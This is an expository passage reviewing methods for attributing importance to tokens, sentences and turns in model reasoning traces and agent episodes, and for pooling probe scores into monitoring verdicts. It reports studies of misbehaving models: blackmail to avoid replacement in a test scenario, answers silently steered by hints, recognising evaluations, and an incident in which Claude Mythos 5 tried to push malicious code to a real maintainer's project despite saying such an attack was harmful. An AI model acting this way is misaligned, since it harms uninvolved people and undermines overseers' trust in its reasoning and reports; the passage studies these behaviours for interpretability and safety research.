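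The text "12" and the activation at "12" are different units, because the activation can include information that attention gathered from everything before it. The paper concludes that information is spread across the whole trace. That fits the results on graduate-level science questions, where every selection rule did about as well as random selection. The conclusion fits mathematics less well, because the numbers are a small, easily identified set, and patching activations at line breaks or sentence endings did not help.

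Some of the apparent success of pruning also comes from the model copying an answer it had already stated in the trace. Papamichalis and Ruane found that these stated answers accounted for a quarter to a half of the accuracy of shortened traces. After they removed the stated answers, no method of scoring tokens did better than keeping a random unbroken block of text.

### Three measures of a sentence

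Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, chose the sentence as a compromise between the token and the paragraph, which may mix several reasoning steps. They studied a 14-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1, on ten hard problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, with an average of 144 sentences. A language model sorted the sentences into categories such as planning, calculation and "uncertainty management", which includes backtracking. The researchers then measured importance in three ways:

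1. **Resampling.** The model writes 100 continuations without the sentence and 100 with it. The researchers drop the cases in which the replacement sentence means much the same as the original, then measure how far apart the two distributions of final answers are.
2. **Receiver heads.** Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences. A sentence scores highly if these heads keep attending to it from far ahead in the text.
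3. **Attention suppression.** The researchers block all attention to one sentence and measure how much the predictions change in each later sentence.

Planning and backtracking sentences had the largest effects under resampling, larger than those of calculations or recalled facts. The receiver heads also attended most to planning, backtracking and checking sentences. Bogdan and colleagues call such sentences "thought anchors".

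The methods agree much less about individual sentences. The rank correlation between receiver-head attention and the resampling effect on later text was 0.22. The correlation between suppression and resampling was 0.20 overall and positive in 19 of 20 traces, and it rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this agreement substantial for noisy measures of partly different things. Still, with correlations this low, the methods will often rank different sentences first.

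Forced answering, an older method, gives a different answer even about which categories of sentence matter most. Researchers interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. By this measure, calculations mattered most. One of the problems, finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has, shows how both results can be right. The model first pursued 20, based on five digits at four bits each, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary, so the answer is 19. Suppose the model now plans to check by converting to decimal, and later does so. The table gives invented chances of a correct answer before and after each sentence.

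| Sentence | Forced to answer at once | Free to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: "Let me convert it to decimal" | 20% → 20% | 40% → 90% |
| Calculation: "419,430 needs 19 bits" | 20% → 95% | 90% → 95% |

The plan contains no answer, so it doesn't help a model that has to stop there and answer. But once the plan is written, the calculation nearly always follows, so the plan rates as important under resampling. The token results are similar, in that numbers matter for an immediate answer and forks matter for where the text goes next.

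### Deleting one piece of a finished trace

Resampling is expensive. A trace of 144 sentences with 100 rollouts at each needs 14,400 continuations. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, offer a cheaper method called AttriCoT, which generates no new text. The user divides the prompt and the output into units of any kind. AttriCoT deletes one unit at a time, runs the model over what remains, and records how probable each later unit still is. It then fits a linear model for each later unit $t$:

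$$F_t = \gamma_t + \sum_{k<t} \beta_{k,t}\, z_k$$

Here $F_t$ is the log probability of unit $t$, $z_k$ is 1 if the earlier unit $k$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and $\beta_{k,t}$ is the importance of $k$ for $t$. The number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of units.

With one deletion at a time, $\beta_{k,t}$ is the drop caused by deleting $k$ alone, unless the user adds an optional penalty on large coefficients. Single deletions can understate importance, as with the backup heads in GPT-2. If a trace states an intermediate result twice, both copies may get a score near zero even if the later text depends on one of them being there. A version that also deletes random pairs usually did slightly better.

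Wei and colleagues compared methods on four models and five datasets by deleting the units each method ranked highest and measuring how much less probable the later text became. On four of the datasets, AttriCoT scored 3% to 21% higher than the stronger version of the attention-suppression method from *Thought Anchors*. On the fifth, a set of logic puzzles, the two methods scored nearly the same, and the *Thought Anchors* method was slightly ahead for one model.

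The test somewhat favours AttriCoT because it scores methods by the same operation that AttriCoT uses to make its ranking. The comparison also leaves out resampling, which shows what the model would have written instead, whereas AttriCoT shows what this particular text depends on. The two methods can give different results for a sentence that is essential to the next line as written but easy to replace.

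### Adding up tokens

Any score for a sentence or paragraph has to combine its tokens somehow. Suppose deleting an early sentence affects two later units:

| Later unit | Tokens | Log probability lost per token | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 40 | 0.1 | 4.0 | 0.1 |
| Short | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The long unit depends more on the deleted sentence when measured by the sum, but the short unit does when measured by the mean. Both results are correct. The long unit as a whole became about 55 times less likely and the short one about 7 times, but the average drop per token was larger in the short unit. Wei and colleagues define their score with the sum but use the mean in practice so that length does not decide the result. The choice does not change the ranking of causes for a single later unit, because that unit's length is fixed. It does matter when adding up a sentence's influence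 over all later units or comparing one part of a trace with another.

There is a way of assigning credit whose totals do not depend on how one cuts the text. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, define $V(h)$ as the model's chance of reaching the right answer if it continues from the text $h$. A step's credit is $V$ after the step minus $V$ before it. If the step has $m$ tokens, and $h_j$ is the text after the first $j$ of them, then

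$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[V(h_j)-V(h_{j-1})\big] = V(h_m)-V(h_0)$$

because every value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Say a step raises the chance of success from 0.40 to 0.70. Cut into three tokens, it might pass through 0.45 and 0.65, which gives credits of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05. Cut into two, it might pass through 0.60, which gives 0.20 and 0.10. The total is 0.30 either way, but "the most important token" is a different piece of text with a different score.

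The identity also holds for sentences within paragraphs, provided the measure is a difference between two values. *Thought Anchors* uses a divergence between distributions, which is never negative, and the divergences for individual sentences don't sum to the divergence for the paragraph. Suppose one sentence makes a mistake that lowers the chance of success from 0.9 to 0.5, and the next corrects it, raising the chance back to 0.9. If there are only two possible answers, the divergences are 0.37 and 0.51, so a study of sentences finds two important ones, while a study of paragraphs finds no effect because the chance of success is 0.9 both before and after the paragraph.

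Testing smaller units also takes far more samples. He and Li show that the number of rollouts needed to tell whether an effect is positive or negative grows with the inverse square of its size. By their bound, 82 rollouts from each point are enough for an effect of 0.30 at 95% confidence. If ten tokens share that effect equally, each needs about 8,200, and there are ten times as many units to test. The work on forking tokens suggests, however, that effects are often spread unevenly.

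Sentences have this problem too. With 100 rollouts on each side, a difference between two success rates has a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. That is precise enough to find a strong anchor, but not to rank the minor sentences of a single trace. Averages over many sentences can be more precise. In He and Li's data on 30,000 steps by a small Qwen model, credit averaged only 0.032 in successful traces and −0.021 in failed ones.

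### Where to cut the text

According to *TRACES* (2026), researchers have no agreed definition of a reasoning step. Most start a new step at every blank line, as *Reasoning Jury* (2026) also reports. A language model can mark the steps instead, but *Reasoning Jury* warns that the model may alter the text and that the boundaries change from one attempt to the next. Simple rules can come close to such a model's judgement. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a parser that looks for transition phrases matched GPT-5 Mini's steps 91.5% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, the parser should have split a step further. The best unit can also depend on the method, as *Tokengeist* (2026) found for words and sentences when tracing influence across several turns of a conversation.

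A few studies have checked whether their findings hold when the text is divided differently. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) labelled the paragraphs of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with 17 kinds of mental process, then split 100 traces into sentences and relabelled them. The share of units with just one label rose from 73.2% to 89.0%, and the average number of units per trace rose from 111.7 to 182.3. The share of deduction rose by 6.15 points, while that of "information organisation", which means restating or rearranging earlier results, fell by 3.34. This is expected because a long derivation counts once as a paragraph but many times as sentences.

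Chen and colleagues call the two sets of labels broadly consistent. But one of their main findings is that information organisation is a little over 4 points rarer in incorrect traces than in correct ones, and changing the unit of analysis shifted that category's frequency by almost as much. The finding could still hold, because the change may affect both kinds of trace equally. Reporting the gap for sentences too would show whether it holds.

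Gwak, Son and Kim (2025), in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, predicted which traces are correct by averaging the entropy in each paragraph and counting sudden jumps between consecutive paragraphs. When a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote five traces for each AIME problem, choosing the one with the fewest jumps gave 53% accuracy, compared with 27% for the one with the most. When they repeated the test with fixed windows of 2,048 tokens, the two choices had identical accuracy for every model and dataset (40% for this model on AIME), although they reported that the pattern held.

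The definition of a jump probably explains the ties. A change counts only if it is more than three standard deviations from the trace's average change, and among $n$ numbers none can be more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations from the mean. A trace therefore needs at least 11 changes, or more than 22,500 tokens, to have any jumps. Shorter traces always score zero, however erratic their entropy. A third segmentation, at words such as "but" and "wait", kept the expected order for jumps in seven of nine comparisons. A companion measure, the variance of entropy over the whole trace, kept it in only four, with two ties and three reversals.

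Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) claim in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* that segmentation determines how much the choice of pruning method matters. They shortened reasoning traces and trained smaller models on the result. To choose what to delete, they used entropy, surprise (how improbable the actual token was) or LLMLingua2, a model trained to recognise important words. When they deleted whole steps, the smaller models reached similar accuracy with all three methods. When they deleted individual tokens, entropy and surprise failed badly under heavy pruning, especially in mathematics, because they removed about twice as large a share of the numbers and symbols as LLMLingua2 did. Exempting numbers and symbols from deletion largely closed the gap.

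Lyu and colleagues explain the result for steps by saying that the criteria agree on 70% to 80% of the steps to keep, which they call a shared "backbone". Their measure is the number of steps that both criteria keep, divided by the number that at least one keeps. It needs comparing with chance. If each criterion kept steps at random, the expected overlap would be:

| Share deleted | Entropy and LLMLingua2 | Surprise and LLMLingua2 | Entropy and surprise | Expected by chance |
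|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 30% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.33 |

The last column assumes that the target is a share of steps. Only entropy and surprise, which are closely related, clearly agree more than chance would predict. The students' similar accuracy is therefore better evidence that many steps can replace one another than that every criterion finds the same backbone of steps. The success of random sentences in the other pruning experiments also supports this interpretation.

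### One trace or many

Even a perfect analysis of one trace describes only one of the texts the model might have written. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that explaining why a model did something requires the whole distribution of possible traces, which they approximate by resampling from many points in the trace.

Their main example is a test scenario in which models sometimes threaten to expose a man's affair, apparently to protect themselves. The traces contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which a reader of one trace would naturally take as the reason for the threat. The researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 rollouts for every sentence.

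At first, the resampling method from *Thought Anchors* gave all kinds of sentence roughly equal importance. It could understate a sentence's effect because a deleted idea often comes back. Suppose a model blackmails in 90% of rollouts if it has formed a plan to do so and in 10% if it hasn't. After the plan is deleted, 80% of rollouts restate it later, so the rate falls only to 74%. The measured effect is 16 points, but the plan's actual effect is 80 points.

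Macar and colleagues therefore resampled each time the idea reappeared, until it no longer did. They counted the attempts this took and measured the effect on the outcome in traces that didn't contain the idea at all. Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, taking about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences that formed a plan now appeared more important. The explanation for the decision changed from a stated wish to survive to noticing leverage and planning how to use it.

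The result for plans follows partly from the method. One of the planning sentences proposes to email the man and make clear that his affair will be exposed, so keeping only the traces that never contain a similar sentence comes close to keeping only those without blackmail. Self-preservation sentences don't overlap with blackmail in this way, so the low figure for self-preservation is more informative.

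Repeated sampling also changed a conclusion about how much editing a chain of thought affects behaviour. Earlier researchers had tested this by inserting handwritten sentences. In the blackmail scenario and one about whistleblowing, handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns had almost no effect, which could suggest that the text hardly matters. When the researchers instead sampled until the model itself produced a sentence with that meaning, the effects were much larger, and for some target sentences the behaviour stopped completely. Models often ignored or soon overrode the handwritten sentences.

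For decisions about job candidates, the researchers changed the unit again, to groups of similar sentences from different traces. They took 500 traces for each version of a résumé and resampled once from every sentence. One rollout provides almost no information about a single sentence, but grouping similar sentences gave them many rollouts to analyse together. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified strongly favoured rejection, and mentions of irrelevant strengths, such as speaking Spanish, often did too.

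In a further experiment, no individual sentence was decisive. The model answered multiple-choice questions that included a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. The researchers moved the first part of each such trace to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more of the trace they moved, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. Hinted traces also contained the word "wait" 30% less often. The hint had apparently influenced many small choices, including whether to reconsider.

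Macar and colleagues say that their result challenges the idea that self-preservation drives blackmail, but they removed sentences about self-preservation, and a concern for survival could shape a whole trace without appearing in it, if a hint can. A more direct test of the motive would be to remove the threat to the model from the prompt and compare the rates of blackmail.

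## Whole episodes: what a model says in one answer and does over a long task

A chain of thought consists entirely of the model's own words, but in a long task much of what the model reads comes from elsewhere. An agent that runs a command sees the result before it chooses the next one, so its early actions change its later evidence. If it searches the wrong folder, it reads "no files found" and may conclude that the file doesn't exist. The probability of an episode therefore has two parts:

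$$P(\text{episode}) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the text the model can read at step $t$, $\pi$ is the model, $a_t$ is its action, $E$ is the environment, and $o_t$ is the result the environment returns. Resampling a reasoning trace requires only $\pi$, but resampling an episode also requires $E$, which researchers usually have to simulate.

Long episodes also exceed the amount of text a model can read at once. Software then replaces the history with a summary that the model writes, a step called compaction. After that, $h_t$ contains the model's account of what it did instead of the full record.

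### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a cybersecurity exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

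During that run, Mythos 5 referred to people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In AISI's technical report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. They compacted the transcript into a summary at the point where the model was about to submit the code, and replaced misleading words such as "personas". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that an attack would have real consequences.

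The researchers had the model resume the task from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the results of its commands. They also gave the model each version and asked it a direct question, such as whether continuing would harm a real person. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from zero to 16 clarifications.

With about four clarifications of who would be harmed, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet with 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 replays (95% confidence interval 86% to 100%). When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 (about 3% to 31%). The samples are small, but the difference is clear. Because the explicit ban changed its behaviour in most replays, the model had not simply ignored the edited summary.

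The 100% rate applies only to episodes that had already reached the point just before this action. The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios, each starting with a summary of failed attempts at a security challenge. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of these runs. In the original test, where runs started from the beginning, 9 of 43 (21%) included any kind of unsanctioned action. Reporting an attack rate for "the model" therefore requires specifying where the runs started and which conduct counts.

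### What "the model knows this is harmful" could mean

The same claim about knowledge calls for different evidence at each unit.

| Unit | What the claim would mean | Result in the replays |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | Asked directly, the model says the attack would harm someone | Usually true of Mythos 5 after about four clarifications |
| Reasoning during the task | The model raises the harm without being asked | In 11% to 57% of episodes with an attack, depending on the model |
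| Whole episode | Information about the harm changes what the model does | No change in Mythos 5's attack rate with up to 16 clarifications |

The first claim can be true while the third is false, just as a probe could find a rhyme at a newline even though most models didn't use that rhyme. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this.

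Some of the gap could come from comparing one answer with many opportunities to act. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of taking up the attack on any given turn. Then $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%, of 50-turn episodes would contain an attack. AISI also counted preparing for an attack as continuing it.

The model's answers also changed as it worked. In the 25 replays with 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As the attack went on, the model said more often that the maintainer was simulated and that the attack would help with its task. New evidence doesn't seem to explain the shift. Another Claude model, Opus 5, reviewed the command results and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 replays, for a link in one, and neither way in six.

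Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", because the bad arguments always favoured continuing. In the most common one, the model took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which human programmers use too, as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent. This complicates the claim that Mythos 5 attacked knowing that the attack was harmful. An answer given before the episode resumes may differ from what the model would say 30 turns later. The researchers could use the answers they already have to compare what the model said after each turn with what it did next.

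The wording of the question also affected the results. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Perhaps asking about harm prompts a model to assume there is someone to harm.

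The seventh model, Opus 5.5, never attacked in the replays. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they realised they were being tested. Evidence about whether models recognise tests also depends on the unit of analysis. In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when asked afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified one 45% of the time. If a model doesn't mention something during a task, that is only weak evidence that it couldn't have recognised it.

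### Tracing a claim back through the conversation

The word "personas" shows how a guess can survive compaction. Once the summary contains the guess, the model can repeat it in later turns without rereading the evidence. *Tokengeist* studies this problem in conversations between customers and AI agents, and calls it "provenance collapse" when an analysis stops at an intermediate restatement and misses the original source.

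In one example, an agent tells an airline customer at turn 28 that travel insurance will provide a full refund. The claim rests on an eligibility decision at turn 24, which combined the customer's health reason from turn 23 with a booking record from turn 9. The agent had found that record using an ID the customer gave at turn 3. A single attribution pass gives its highest score to turn 27, which confirms the cancellation but does not mention insurance.

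*Tokengeist* instead repeats the attribution. It selects up to three earlier turns that most influenced the claim, then does the same for any of those turns that the agent wrote. From a tool's result, it goes to the turn that called the tool, and it stops at messages from the user or the system. On a benchmark of simulated airline and retail conversations, this raised the average share of original sources found (source recall) from 18% to 87% for the two strongest attention-based methods.

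Distance in turns alone doesn't explain why a single pass fails. Among sources within four turns of the claim on a second benchmark, a single pass using average attention found 65% of those one step away in the chain of dependence, but only 30% of those two or three steps away.

The method computes influence on tokens, scores sentences, and gives each turn the score of its highest-scoring sentence. The researchers also tried scoring single words, using about 60 claims from each benchmark. With average attention, scoring sentences worked better than scoring words, raising edge F1 by 0.16 on one benchmark and 0.13 on the other. Edge F1 combines the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of correct links found. Scoring words worked better with AttnTrace, which repeatedly measures attention over random parts of the context. On the airline and retail conversations, scoring words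 instead of sentences raised AttnTrace's edge F1 by 0.07 and its source recall by 0.28.

Models often attend strongly to punctuation, which helps explain why sentences suit average attention. Suppose a relevant turn has ten words that score 0.01 each and a full stop that scores 0.05, while an irrelevant turn has ten words that score 0.001 each and a full stop that scores 0.06. The irrelevant turn scores higher if the unit is the word, 0.06 to 0.05, but the relevant turn scores higher if token scores are summed over each sentence, 0.15 to 0.07. AttnTrace may benefit from words because they let it include or exclude smaller pieces of context, but they also make it much slower. Even with sentences, average attention did far better overall on those conversations, with an edge F1 of 0.53 in Llama 3.1 8B compared with 0.20 for AttnTrace.

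These scores measure agreement with reference graphs that language models produced and people partly checked. In the airline and retail conversations, the models doing the attribution hadn't written the agent's turns. The results therefore show where a claim's information appears in the record, but not why the agent made the claim. In AISI's replays, removing the misleading word "personas" from the summary did not stop the attack, so tracing that word to its source would not have been enough to explain the attack.

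### From token scores to one verdict

Probes raise a similar problem because they score one activation at a time, while a user may want a verdict on a whole response or conversation. A linear probe gives token $t$ the score $s_t = w^\top h_t$, where $h_t$ is now the activation at that token and $w$ is the probe's direction. Researchers then pool the scores by taking their mean, their maximum or just the last one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also describes a compromise, the maximum of rolling means:

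$$\max_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} s_{i+t}$$

This averages the scores in every window of $T$ neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. The choice can decide which text looks most harmful. Consider three texts of 1,000 tokens each, with a window of ten tokens:

| Text | Mean | Maximum | Maximum of rolling means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: ten neighbouring tokens score 5, the rest 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 5 |
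| Harmless: every token scores 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Harmless: one odd token scores 6, the rest 0 | 0.006 | 6 | 0.6 |

The mean ranks the mildly suspicious text first because the harmful passage is short and the rest of its text dilutes the signal. The maximum ranks the text with one odd token first. Only the rolling mean ranks the harmful text first, because its window matches the length of the harmful passage.

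Longer texts make both the mean and the maximum harder to use. If the harmful text grew to 20,000 tokens, its mean would fall to 0.0025. Its maximum would stay at 5, but harmless texts of that length would trigger more false alarms. If each harmless token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless text of 1,000 tokens triggers an alarm about 10% of the time, and one of 20,000 tokens about 86% of the time. A threshold that works for single answers may therefore be useless for whole episodes.

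Some probes learn how much weight to give each token, using a softmax that makes the weights add up to 1. This can also dilute a signal. If one token scores 5 points higher than each of the others, it gets 60% of the weight among 100 other tokens but only 1.5% among 10,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that such probes triggered too often on long contexts, and replaced the softmax with a maximum, partly to prevent dilution.

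Experiments disagree about which method is best. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tried to detect answers containing invented facts, and the maximum beat the mean in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The average gain was 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points of AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random bad answer above a random good one. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicted correctness from how widely attention heads spread their attention. There, the mean was best or tied for best, and the maximum was within about 2 percentage points of AUC. A likely reason for the disagreement is that an invented name can occupy just a few tokens, whereas a head's attention pattern may be informative throughout the answer.

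The best choice can vary by topic even within one study. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, while the maximum across tokens worked best for social and governance topics. The last token's activation includes information from earlier tokens, but *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that this information is compressed and filtered, so pooling can recover information that no single position retains.

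*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum over tokens did worse than using the last token in every comparison. But the researchers had fitted the probe's direction at the last token and applied it to all the others. The result shows that a direction fitted at one position may not transfer to the rest, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on every token would do worse.

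Pooling also affects what a probe could add to the Mythos 5 case. If we took the maximum of the probe's scores, "the model represents the harm" would mean that it did so at least once in the episode, while with the mean it would mean that the model did so to some degree throughout. The clarified summaries mention real-world consequences, so the maximum score over all tokens could come from text that the model had only read. Scoring only the tokens that Mythos 5 wrote just before each action would avoid this and show whether the signal weakened as its answers changed.
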